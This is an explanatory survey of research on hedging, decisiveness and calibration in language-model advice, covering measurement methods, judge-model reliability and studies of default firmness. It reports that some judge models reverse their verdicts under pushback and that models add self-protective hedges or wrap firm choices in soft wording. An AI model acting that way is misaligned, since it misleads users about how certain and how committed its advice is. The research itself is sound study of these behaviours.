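# Hedging and decisiveness in language-model recommendations: what happens when a model is told to be tentative

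## What hedging is, and what it means to ask a model for it

Hedging is the use of words that weaken a speaker's commitment to a claim, as when "the bridge is safe" becomes "the bridge is probably safe". Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, also hedge, and people who ask them for advice often want them to hedge more. A user might add "don't overclaim" to a question about a mortgage, or a company that builds a product on a model might give it a standing instruction to answer cautiously. Both expect a more tentative recommendation, but they don't always get one, partly because "tentative" can mean more than one thing.

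### Hedges and boosters

The linguist George Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, introduced the term for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". Lakoff was interested in categories with unclear boundaries. The sentence "A penguin is sort of a bird" is more or less true, but "A robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin is fully a bird. Lakoff's list of hedges also included "very" and "really", which most linguists today would put in the opposite class.

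The modern sense of hedging is narrower. Hyland (2005), in *Stance and engagement*, drew on 240 research articles and defined hedges as devices like "possible", "might" and "perhaps" that writers use to withhold complete commitment to a proposition. Boosters, such as "clearly", "obviously" or "certainly", strengthen commitment.

Some hedges make the content of a claim less precise, and others show that the speaker is less committed to it. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) takes this distinction from 1982 work by Ellen Prince and colleagues. "His feet were sort of blue" is vague about the colour, while in "I think his feet were blue" the colour is exact but the speaker is unsure of it. The second type usually matters more in advice, because the reader wants to know how far to trust the recommendation.

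*Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (Hyland, 2005) lists three reasons academic writers hedge. A hedge can make a claim more precise, because "X may cause Y" is the accurate statement when the evidence is incomplete. It can protect the writer if the claim turns out to be wrong. It can also show respect for readers by leaving them room to disagree. A single "may" can serve all three purposes, and Hyland concedes that it is often impossible to identify one motive. How much writers hedge also varies by setting. Hyland counted 18.5 hedges per 1,000 words in philosophy articles and 9.6 in physics articles, and found almost three times as many in research articles as in textbooks from the same fields. An instruction to "hedge more" therefore doesn't specify how much to hedge or which of the three purposes the extra hedges should serve.

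### Soft wording and no choice

Suppose a user writes that her present job pays $80,000 a year and that a start-up of twelve people has offered her $68,000 and some shares. She asks whether she should leave. A model could answer in any of these ways:

- (a) "Take the start-up job. It pays $12,000 less, but the shares will more than make up for that."
- (b) "I would probably take the start-up job. It pays $12,000 less, but the shares might make up for that."
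- (c) "It depends on what matters most to you. The start-up pays $12,000 less, and it comes with shares. Your present job is safer."

Answers (a) and (b) make the same choice, though (a) is worded firmly and (b) more softly, while (c) makes no choice.

Two notions distinguish these. The first is decisiveness, which is how likely a claim would seem to a reader to be true, judging only by the answer's wording. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines it for one claim at a time. In the paper's example, a model describes Barack Obama as an American politician, then adds that it thinks he was born in 1961 but isn't sure. Only the first claim is decisive. Answer (b) is mixed in the same way, since it states the $12,000 difference flatly and softens only the recommendation and the forecast about the shares.

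The second notion is commitment, which for a recommendation means whether the answer settles on one option, however soft the wording. Answers (a) and (b) both do this, but (c) does not, even though it has hardly a soft word after its opening "it depends" and its remaining claims are about as decisive as those in (a). Yona and colleagues note that a speaker can convey uncertainty implicitly, by naming alternatives, as well as explicitly, with hedging expressions. They study only the explicit form.

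"Be more tentative" could therefore mean moving from (a) to (b) or from (a) to (c). In (b), the person who asked gets a recommendation she can weigh or argue with, plus a fair warning that the shares are a gamble, while (c) only restates her question in a slightly more organised form. That may still be the right reply when the facts are as limited as they are here. Researchers' scoring scales often combine the two kinds of reply. *Jagged Judges* (2026), for instance, uses a single five-point scale for hedging that runs from a direct argument without caveats, through an argument with several, to a reply in which it is hard to find a position.

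### Cautious replies that contain no hedge

A hedge has to weaken a claim, but a model can also be cautious by making no recommendation. Besides answer (c), it can do this in at least three ways: refuse ("I can't advise on career decisions"), defer to an expert ("a financial adviser is the right person to ask"), or ask a clarifying question ("how many months could you live on your savings?").

Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, use "abstention" to mean declining to answer. They argue that a model should ideally abstain when its answer would be wrong or unsafe, or when the question has no answer. They treat hedge words as a possible signal that the model ought to abstain. On that view, a hedge such as "perhaps" is part of an answer that abstention should sometimes replace. Yona and colleagues also distinguish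 hedging from abstention. They leave unanswered questions out of their scores because there is no claim whose decisiveness anyone could rate.

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), an experiment on how the phrasing of a request changes the amount of hedging, uses a broader definition that counts general refusals along with "maybe" and "perhaps". A fall in hedging could then mean fewer qualifiers or fewer refusals, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell which.

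A clarifying question addresses a different problem from a hedge. Sometimes a request leaves out a fact that the answer depends on, and a model that answers anyway has in effect assumed that fact. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) makes this point about underspecified questions. The user in the example never mentioned her savings. Answers (a) and (b) both assume that she can afford the pay cut. The "probably" in (b) gives her no hint of this assumption, but the question about her savings would.

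These replies can also include a firm choice. For example, "Take the start-up job, but have a lawyer read the share agreement first" both commits to an option and defers to an expert.

### Prompts and training

A prompt is the text a model receives before it writes. In most chat products it has two parts. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which apply to every conversation and which users often never see. The user prompt is what the person types. A request for caution can appear in either. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) put instructions about expressing uncertainty in the system prompt, so that the same text applied to many different questions. *Demands Are All You Need* used a neutral system prompt about being a helpful assistant and put the wording under test after the user's question. The two parts can also conflict, as when a bank's system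 prompt calls for caution and a customer types "just tell me".

A model responds to such text mostly because of how it was trained. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The model can then continue a document, but it doesn't reliably do what somebody asks. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with suitable responses, and the benefit carries over to requests outside the examples. Preference training then moves the model toward answers that human raters, or a model of their ratings, score higher. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

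If raters reward confident answers during preference training, the model will tend to become more confident, whether or not its knowledge has improved. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, suspect that this has happened. *Demands Are All You Need* offers the opposite guess for divisive questions, that raters prefer a guarded reply presenting several views. Both could be right, for different sorts of question. Either way, a model told to be tentative already has tendencies in how firmly it writes.

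### Five ways to ask for caution

A tentativeness instruction is any prompt text meant to make an answer more cautious. There are five kinds, which are easiest to tell apart by what would count as ignoring each one.

| Kind | Sample wording | What would count as ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | "Hedge your answer." | An answer with no hedges |
| Conditional command | "Hedge if you are unsure." | A flat statement of something the model is unsure about |
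| Permission | "Feel free to add caveats." | Nothing, since a plain answer is also fine |
| Demand for accuracy | "Avoid inaccuracies." | A false or overstated claim |
| Principle of caution | "Good advice never sounds surer than the evidence." | Advice that sounds surer than the evidence |

The direct command is the crudest. A model can satisfy it by dropping "perhaps" into any sentence, including one that was perfectly certain.

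An instruction to hedge only when uncertain requires more of a model. Yona and colleagues told models that if they were uncertain about an answer, they should "convey this uncertainty linguistically by precisely hedging this answer". To comply, a model has to recognize its own uncertainty and express it in wording of matching strength. An answer without hedges may comply fully if the model was sure, but the text alone doesn't show whether it was.

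Polite requests often include permissions. *Demands Are All You Need* invited the model to "feel free to share any caveats or nuances you think are important". This does not require the model to share any, so an answer without caveats may disappoint the user but does not disobey the request.

Asking a model for accuracy doesn't explicitly tell it to hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee asked for summaries of scientific texts with the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". Someone who writes this presumably wants the summary to keep the original's qualifications, but a model could take it as a request to get the names and numbers right. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave a more explicit instruction, asking models to revise paragraphs from research papers so that each claim was as strong as the evidence warranted. Taken literally, that could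 call for firmer wording as often as softer wording.

A stated principle is the least specific because it describes good conduct in general and leaves the model to infer how it applies to the question. In the job example, the principle in the table could lead to answer (b), answer (c), or a question about what the shares are worth.

### Four outcomes

Suppose that the model writes answer (a) when nobody asks for caution. Someone then adds a tentativeness instruction, and one of four things happens.

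The model may hedge more, and in the right places. Answer (b) does this by keeping the arithmetic firm and turning the forecast about the shares into a "might". There are two standards for where hedges belong. Yona and colleagues use the model's intrinsic confidence, which is how consistently it gives the same answer when asked the same question many times. Hedging is faithful when the model hedges each claim to the degree that this confidence is low. A model that recommended the start-up in nineteen runs out of twenty would misdescribe its own behaviour by saying "I really can't say", as would a model that recommended it in only eleven and said flatly "take the job". Liao and colleagues instead check whether the material in front of the model supports a given qualification. The two standards can give different results because a model can consistently give a wrong answer.

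The second outcome is more hedging in the wrong places: "Take the start-up job. It appears to pay roughly $12,000 less, but the shares will more than make up for that." The model has hedged the pay difference, which is simple subtraction, and left its one risky prediction as firm as before. Someone who only counted hedges would still score this as a success. Liao and colleagues describe a case in which a model adds a qualification with no basis in its material, which does little except make the claim harder to fault. That is close to the self-protective hedging on Hyland's list, and it makes readers do more work without telling them anything.

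The model may also give answer (a) again. That is plainly a failure if the instruction was "hedge your answer", but not if it was "feel free to add caveats".

The last outcome is reversal, in which the instruction makes answers more decisive or more sweeping than they would have been without it. For example, a user who asks for care might be told, "Leave. Start-up jobs are better for people at your stage, and shares like these pay off." Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, establishing a reversal requires comparing many answers with and without the instruction. Peters and Chin-Yee made such a comparison on models from 2023 to 2025 and found that most of them drew broader conclusions when told to be accurate than when given a plain request. The overbroad claims in their study were not necessarily firmer, since they often contained "may" or "suggests". Similarly, "Start-up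 jobs may be better for engineers" is softer than answer (a) but covers many more people.

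## How hedging and decisiveness are measured

Researchers commonly use four methods to measure whether an instruction made an answer more tentative. They count the hedge words, ask a judge model (a language model that scores other models' answers) to rate the whole answer, score how decisive each claim sounds, or give the model being tested a list of options that includes "uncertain" and record which one it picks.

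These measures can give conflicting results for the same text. The table applies them to the three answers about the start-up job. Answer (a) recommended the job firmly, (b) recommended it softly, and (c) replied "it depends" and made no choice. The word counts are exact, but the other entries are plausible scores given for illustration.

| Measure | (a) Firm | (b) Soft | (c) "It depends" |
|---|---|---|---|
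| Words from one published hedge list | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rating from 1 (no hedging) to 5 (extreme hedging) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Decisiveness of the recommendation, from 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | No recommendation to score |
| Pick from "take it", "stay" and "uncertain" | Take it | Take it | Uncertain |

### Counting hedge words

Counting takes the least effort of the methods. A program counts how often words and phrases from a researcher's list appear in each answer, then divides the total by the answer's length. For example, *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports hedges and boosters per sentence, using a list derived from Hyland's work. Dividing by length matters because a longer answer gives any pattern more chances to appear, as *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) notes.

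The counts in the table use a list of hedging words from *Who Flips?* (2026), a study of models that change their answers when given a counterargument. The list includes "but", "while" and "although", and leaves out "probably". Answer (a) therefore gets a point for its "but", while the evasive answer (c) gets none and looks like the firmest of the three. The program also finds listed words inside longer ones, so "The mayor contributed" would count as two hedges ("may" and "but"). *Who Flips?* does present its lists only as rough proxies.

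*Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) shows that a list of hedging terms can include many that don't hedge. The researchers merged two earlier lists into one of 536 terms. Three reviewers judged that 386 of them made a statement less certain, 46 made it more certain ("definitely", "always") and 104 did neither ("atypical"). Counting every listed term as a hedge would therefore be wrong for 28% of the list, including words like "definitely". The reviewers' agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they disagreed about some terms.

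A better list of hedges would still not show whether the content of an answer had changed. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), which had models analyse data under different kinds of social pressure, used both a hedge count and a judge model that distinguished changes of fact from changes of tone. When the data contained a confounder (another variable that could explain the apparent effect), "brutal negative pressure" changed only the tone in 25 of 30 answers, compared with 2 of 30 under a neutral prompt. The models hedged more and flagged more limitations under this pressure, but never changed their factual claims.

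### Rating the whole answer

A judge model can recognise hedges that a word list omits. It receives the answer, a definition of hedging and a description of each point on a scale, and it returns a score. The five-point scale in *Jagged Judges* defines hedging as opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats. *Clash of Languages* (2026) uses the same scale for answers in other languages, where an English word list would not work.

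A hedging score depends heavily on how hedging is defined. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) scores hedging from 0 to 4 and defines it as language that signals nuance, uncertainty or the limits of the speaker's own view. It gives no points for filler that doesn't limit certainty or for simply giving in to the other person. An answer that sets out two opposing arguments in flat, confident sentences would score high on the *Jagged Judges* hedging scale but probably low on this one.

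A single rating also doesn't show where the hedges are, and soft wording can be mistaken for a failure to choose, as the 5 for answer (c) shows.

*Wrong with Confidence* counts refusals and requests for clarification separately, then reports what share of the remaining answers contain hedges. It also uses the terms coverage, for the share of prompts a model answers, and selective risk, for the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model answers 90 questions out of 100 and gets 18 wrong. When told to be careful, it answers 50 and gets 5 wrong. Its selective risk falls from 20% to 10%, but its coverage falls from 90% to 50%.

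### Scoring each claim

Yona and colleagues use a judge model to score how decisive a claim sounds. The judge picks out the claim in an answer and, guided by a few scored examples, scores it from 0 to 1. It first splits longer answers into separate claims. In answer (b), the pay difference would score close to 1, the recommendation perhaps 0.7 and the forecast about the shares perhaps 0.5.

Some earlier research recorded only whether a claim had a hedge, which treats "almost certainly" and "possibly" as the same. A graded score for each claim distinguishes them and also shows which claims were hedged. This is the most useful of the four measures for checking whether a model puts caveats on the right claims.

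The score also does not measure how many people a claim covers, so it misses one way an answer can become more sweeping. It cannot score a recommendation that the model never made.

### Offering "uncertain" as an option

A researcher can measure commitment without having anyone judge the wording by asking the model to choose from a fixed list, such as "take it", "stay" and "uncertain". The share of each choice over many repetitions shows how often the model commits itself. If an instruction moves choices from "take it" to "uncertain", commitment has fallen. But this method records "take it, no question" and "take it, I suppose" as the same choice. It also doesn't show why a model chose "uncertain", which might be because of balanced evidence, a missing fact or the appeal of a safe middle option.

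Models seem to favor moderate phrases. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of 100 simulated probability estimates and asked them to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. A score from 0 to 1 measured how well the order of a model's phrases matched the order of the numbers. GPT-5.4 reached 0.96 on likelihood, but no model exceeded 0.40 on certainty. Most picks were moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain", regardless of the data.

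Some of this was reasonable. Even the most spread-out estimates in the test had a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so "completely uncertain" would not have described any of them well. When the researchers scored certainty by the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57. The models were also describing someone else's forecast, not their own doubts. Still, choosing the middle option is weak evidence of real uncertainty.

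A list of options can also change the recommendation itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, underrated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Their exam-style prompts required a choice between A, B, C and D, even if the model would normally have asked a question first. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, ran a partial replication with 17 scenarios of their own. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both in the exam format and with messages like those a patient might type. The models replied freely to the patient-style messages, and two judge models classified their advice. Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% with the patient-style messages.

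That comparison changed the wording of the case and the answer format together. For an asthma emergency, the researchers changed only the format and ran each version 25 times per model:

| Model | Correct with forced choice | Correct in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

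The GPT and Gemini models recommended emergency care in their own words, but usually chose a less urgent option when they had to answer with a single letter. This result comes from one scenario, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself. When they removed the constraints from the original study's published prompts, some models improved and others got worse. So there is no standard correction for the effect of a forced choice, and researchers who want to know what a model recommends in prose have to test that directly.

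### Faithfulness: hedging by the right amount

A fall in decisiveness is only an improvement if the model was too decisive to begin with. Yona and colleagues therefore compare decisiveness with intrinsic confidence, claim by claim:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

The sum runs over all n claims in the answer. The score is 1 when the confidence expressed in each claim exactly matches the model's confidence in it. Too much hedging lowers the score, just as too little does.

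Yona and colleagues estimate confidence by asking the model the same question 20 more times. A judge model then checks each new answer against the original claim, and confidence is 1 minus the share of new answers that contradict it. If 3 of the 20 contradict the claim, confidence is 0.85. This method works best for short factual answers with one claim each.

Liu and colleagues adapted the method for longer answers by asking whether each of the 20 answers supports the claim. A "yes" counts as fully consistent, a "no" as inconsistent and an "n/a" as half consistent. This is stricter than checking for contradiction, because an answer that never mentions the claim doesn't contradict it but doesn't support it either.

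Suppose an answer to the job question makes three claims. An instruction to be tentative then lowers the decisiveness of each one by 0.3:

| Claim | Confidence | Decisiveness before | Gap before | Decisiveness after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start-up pays $12,000 less | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| You should take the job | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| The shares will gain value | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
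| Mean | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.22 |

The instruction lowers mean decisiveness from 0.83 to 0.53, a clear success by that measure, but it also lowers faithfulness from 0.85 to 0.78. The recommendation did need softening, and it moved closer to the right level. The other two claims were already close to the right level, and the instruction pushed them away from it. If the model had lowered only the recommendation, from 0.9 to 0.5, mean decisiveness would have fallen only to 0.70 and faithfulness would have risen to 0.98.

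Averaging faithfulness over a whole test lets a confident model score well without hedging. If a model never hedges, each claim's decisiveness is 1 and its faithfulness equals its confidence, so a model with an average confidence of 0.8 scores 0.8. Yona and colleagues remove this advantage by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence, averaging faithfulness within each band and giving every band equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.05 in the lowest band, 0.95 in the highest and 0.5 overall, so they treat 0.5 as the baseline.

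Some strategies that ignore confidence score above 0.5, however. A model that gave every claim a decisiveness of 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and score 0.75. Yona and colleagues write that answering at a random level of decisiveness also yields 0.5, but this holds only if the random level is always 0 or 1. Levels spread evenly between 0 and 1 would give 0.67. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) point out the same problem in a different test, where always answering 50 on a 100-point scale beats random guessing.

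An instruction could therefore raise a model's score well above 0.5 just by making it hedge every answer moderately. To catch this, researchers also have to check whether the model's decisiveness rises and falls with its confidence. Yona and colleagues checked this and found only a weak correlation in the best-scoring cases they plotted. Their score also omits questions the model declined to answer, and the share of these rose from 1% to 10% when they told models to hedge if uncertain.

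### How far to trust the judges

These measurements rely on a judge model interpreting hedges roughly as people do. Yona and colleagues tested this by rewriting 100 answers to include phrases such as "highly likely". They compared the judge's average score for each phrase with survey responses from human readers and found that the two generally agreed.

When Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on 300 answers, that set-up did much worse. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.21 with the human ratings of the phrases, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the difference may be because the earlier check compared averages, which hide the scatter between individual answers. Liu and colleagues then tried several judge models and prompts. The best combination, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.67, and it reached 0.68 on 800 longer texts that people had rated for decisiveness.

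A correlation of 0.67 means that the judge's scores account for a little under half of the variation in the human ratings. That is probably enough to compare averages over hundreds of answers, but not to determine whether a particular answer is too firm. The figure may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best-performing combination using the same texts.

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven phrases, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people but mostly gave them somewhat higher values. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree with one another about these phrases. Some place "possible" near 0 and others near 50, so the average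 of 37 describes few of them.

The researchers also had each model turn a number into a phrase and, in a separate query, turn that phrase back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, missed by 27.7, which is worse than always answering 50. Mistral 7B did no better than chance. These results are a reason for caution about *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which uses three small models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, to score how confident each hedge phrase sounds. Its design is otherwise good. It collects up to 180 scores per phrase, which gives a spread of values instead of a single number, and it puts the phrases into sentences that nobody can verify. Using unverifiable sentences matters because models read the same phrase as more probable when it is attached to a statement they treat as true, according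 to earlier work by Belem and colleagues that Petridis and colleagues describe.

A model can read "very likely" much as a person does and still use it in answers that are often wrong. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, give the phrase a value of 0.853 for people and 0.355 for GPT-4o. The human figure comes from people's ratings of the phrase. Duan and colleagues fitted the GPT-4o figure to how often the model's answers were right when they contained the phrase, on one set of science questions. Because the GPT-4o figure doesn't measure how the model reads the phrase, it is compatible with the finding that models read these phrases much as people do. The same procedure gave "likely" a value of exactly 0, which looks more like a result of very few examples than a fact about the word.

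Judges also need to be steady. *Jagged Judges* tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on political answers chosen to be borderline. When the researchers simply repeated the request, at most 0.1% of verdicts on hedging changed. Then they pushed back, over as many as ten turns:

| Challenge to the judge | Verdicts changed, "hedged" or "not hedged" | Verdicts changed, five-point scale |
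|---|---|---|
| Claim that three reviewers disagreed | 54% | 32% |
| Arguments from another model, adapted to the judge's replies | 64% | 72% |

On the five-point scale, a verdict counted as changed only if it moved by two points or more. Averaged over all kinds of pressure, the judge GPT-5.2 kept 88.5% of its two-way verdicts on hedging, while the judge Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 12.5%.

In experiments on hedging, researchers normally ask a judge for one verdict and don't challenge it, so the figure for simple repetition is the more relevant one. It suggests that random noise is not a major problem, but it doesn't show that the verdicts were right, because there were no agreed correct ratings for the political answers.

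## How firmly models recommend when nobody asks for caution

The firmer a model's recommendations are by default, the more an instruction to be tentative can soften them. That default varies a great deal. Models hedge heavily when someone describes an unhappy relationship, but they almost never decline to choose when someone asks which of two patients should get a kidney. These findings differ in measure as well as topic, since researchers counted words in the first case and recorded choices in the second.

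### Relationship advice

On the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice, people describe a problem with a partner, strangers reply, and readers vote the replies up or down. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) compared the highest-voted substantial reply to each of 11,565 posts with advice from four small, cheap models. The models received only the text of the post, with no instructions.

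The comparison uses two ratios. The certainty ratio is the share of boosters among all the hedges and boosters in a text. The leave ratio compares words such as "leave", "divorce" and "run" with words such as "stay", "communicate" and "forgive", and is higher when the first group is more common. The last column of the table covers 153 posts on which the forum largely agreed, meaning that at least 70% of the substantial replies used the language of leaving. Many of these posts described abuse, infidelity or threats.

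| Source of advice | Certainty ratio | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-agreement posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit replies | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

All four models hedged more than the forum's commenters and said less about leaving the relationship. For example, one poster's partner monitored her location and restricted her friendships. The top reply began "This is textbook abuse. Leave," while a model asked whether she had tried an open conversation about how his behavior made her feel.

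The leave ratio counts words, so it doesn't measure the share of answers that advised leaving. "Leaving is a big step" raises the ratio, and "communicate your decision to him" lowers it. As a check, two people read 50 pairs of replies. They judged the human reply more in favor of leaving in 76% of pairs and more certain in 72%, so the direction of the difference is probably right even if its size is uncertain.

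Van Nuenen argues that the models have a ceiling on how directive they will be, however clear the case. The table only partly supports this. Every model's leave ratio was higher on the high-agreement posts than on all posts, by 0.14 to 0.20, and the four-model average stayed at about half the human figure. The absolute gap widened, but some widening was likely given that van Nuenen selected these posts for having human replies full of leave words.

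Better evidence comes from 891 posts that all four models, in a separate task, classified as involving some kind of harm. On these posts, the models' leave ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the forum, and they used nine times as much hedging language. On posts where no model identified harm, the models' ratio was 0.28. Their advice was somewhat firmer when they recognized harm, but still much less firm than the forum's.

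Comparing the models with this Reddit forum doesn't show whether they are too soft. Voting there rewards blunt replies from strangers who have heard one side of the story and won't have to deal with the consequences. Van Nuenen acknowledges that these replies are probably more extreme than advice from friends or family. A model could talk about leaving half as much as the forum's users do and still be more directive than most people's friends.

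A prompt can also make the models less tentative. When van Nuenen told them to respond to 500 posts as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in hedging between models and humans shrank by 48%, and the gap in leave language by 38%. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek told one poster to "DUMP HER", while GPT-4.1-nano kept hedging. At least some of the softness is therefore a default rather than a limit on what the models can write. Van Nuenen suspects that safety training causes it but can't separate the effect of that training from other causes.

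### Choosing who gets a kidney

The kidney experiments produced almost the opposite result. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) presented nine models with pairs of patients and asked which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers compared the models' choices with the choices people made in the same kind of dilemma in earlier studies.

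In the first version, the only options were the two patients. Each model judged the same 14 pairs 60 times. People went against the majority choice 17.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. One pair consisted of a 32-year-old with two dependents and an 18-year-old with none, neither of whom drank. GPT-4o chose the 18-year-old every time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the 32-year-old 97% of the time. Someone who consulted only one of these models would get a consistent answer, with no sign that another model consistently chooses the other patient.

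The 17.3% reflects disagreement among people, though, not hesitation by any one person. A single person who judged the same pair 60 times might be just as consistent as GPT-4o. A second version of the experiment tested hesitation more directly by adding the option to flip a coin.

The models rarely chose to flip a coin. People chose the coin significantly more often, and fairly evenly across the scenarios. Claude 3.5 Haiku came closest to the human rate but was still well below it. Dickerson and colleagues then offered other indecisive answers, including "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". These changed the rate somewhat for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare. Presenting each pair in a fresh conversation had a small effect on three models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, then always flipped the coin for two pairs of patients who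 differed only in how much they drank.

Training can make a model less decisive, but it is harder to make it undecided in the same cases as people. The researchers trained four open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 3,960 human decisions. Before training, none of the four had ever chosen to flip a coin instead of making a choice, and afterwards they did so often. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

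These results don't contradict the relationship study, which counted words rather than choices. The same model could hedge in nearly every sentence and still commit to one option.

### Soft wording around a firm choice

Models did this when Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) asked them about ambiguous social situations in *What Did They Mean?* The researchers wrote 24 prompts in which the facts supported several readings. In one, a supervisor had been unusually cold in two meetings, though nothing explicit had happened, and the user wondered whether she was overthinking it. The March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered every prompt once, for 72 answers. The system prompt even told the models that the situation was ambiguous.

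In 63 of the 72 answers, the model gave advice that presupposed one reading of the situation. In 63 answers, though not always the same ones, it used words such as "maybe" or "it seems" while building the answer around a single conclusion. At least 54 answers must therefore have done both.

One prompt asked whether a friend who hadn't repaid a debt had forgotten it or was avoiding it. Gemini hedged its interpretation with "I'd lean more toward" but then recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation", treating the debt as an awkward lapse that the friends could repair. The hedge applied to the diagnosis but not to the advice that relied on it. A similar answer in the job example would be "The shares might do well or badly. When you resign, offer to stay for a month." The second sentence assumes the person will resign, and hedging the first sentence further would not change that.

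The models mixed the two patterns differently:

| Model | Answers with advice that presupposed a reading, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 23 |
| Claude Opus | 16 |

Claude gave the least advice of this kind but most often hedged around a single conclusion, doing so in 22 of 24 answers. A reader judging by tone would probably think its answers were more open to other conclusions than they were.

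These counts call for some caution because one researcher did all the coding and the standard was strict. Some of the 63 answers may have contained advice that would work on either reading, since talking to the friend is reasonable whether the friend forgot the debt or is avoiding it. Yuan and colleagues also report that nine answers preserved the ambiguity, but their counts for each model allow for three at most. The broad pattern still holds, because even a much more lenient count would leave many answers that hedged and then chose.

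### Caution or the status quo?

A model that advises someone to stay with a difficult partner and talk things through might be hedging, or it might favor the status quo. These are hard to tell apart in relationship advice because staying is both the softer suggestion and the status quo. Researchers can separate them by keeping the trade-off the same and changing which option is already in place.

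"Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice", by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026), examines whether models favour plans that are already in place. Models recommended going ahead with a plan 70% of the time when it was already in place and 34% of the time when it was new, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026).

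In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against pausing them. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the chatbot advises keeping it.

The policy test set the trade-off in each of 24 scenarios at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and posed each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Six chatbots produced 28,800 answers, which a judge model sorted into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear". Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a "proceed" recommendation were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two averages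 alone would give a ratio of about 4.5, so the larger figure presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between scenarios.

Hedging can't easily explain this. If the chatbots were merely unsure about the trade-off, they should have been unsure in both versions. In the turbine example, the chatbot instead gave clear but opposite recommendations on the same facts. It was cautious about changing the policy but showed no doubt about its advice. This kind of caution does little for someone who wants a model to admit uncertainty, and it might lead the model to give the wrong answer when there is a good case for change.

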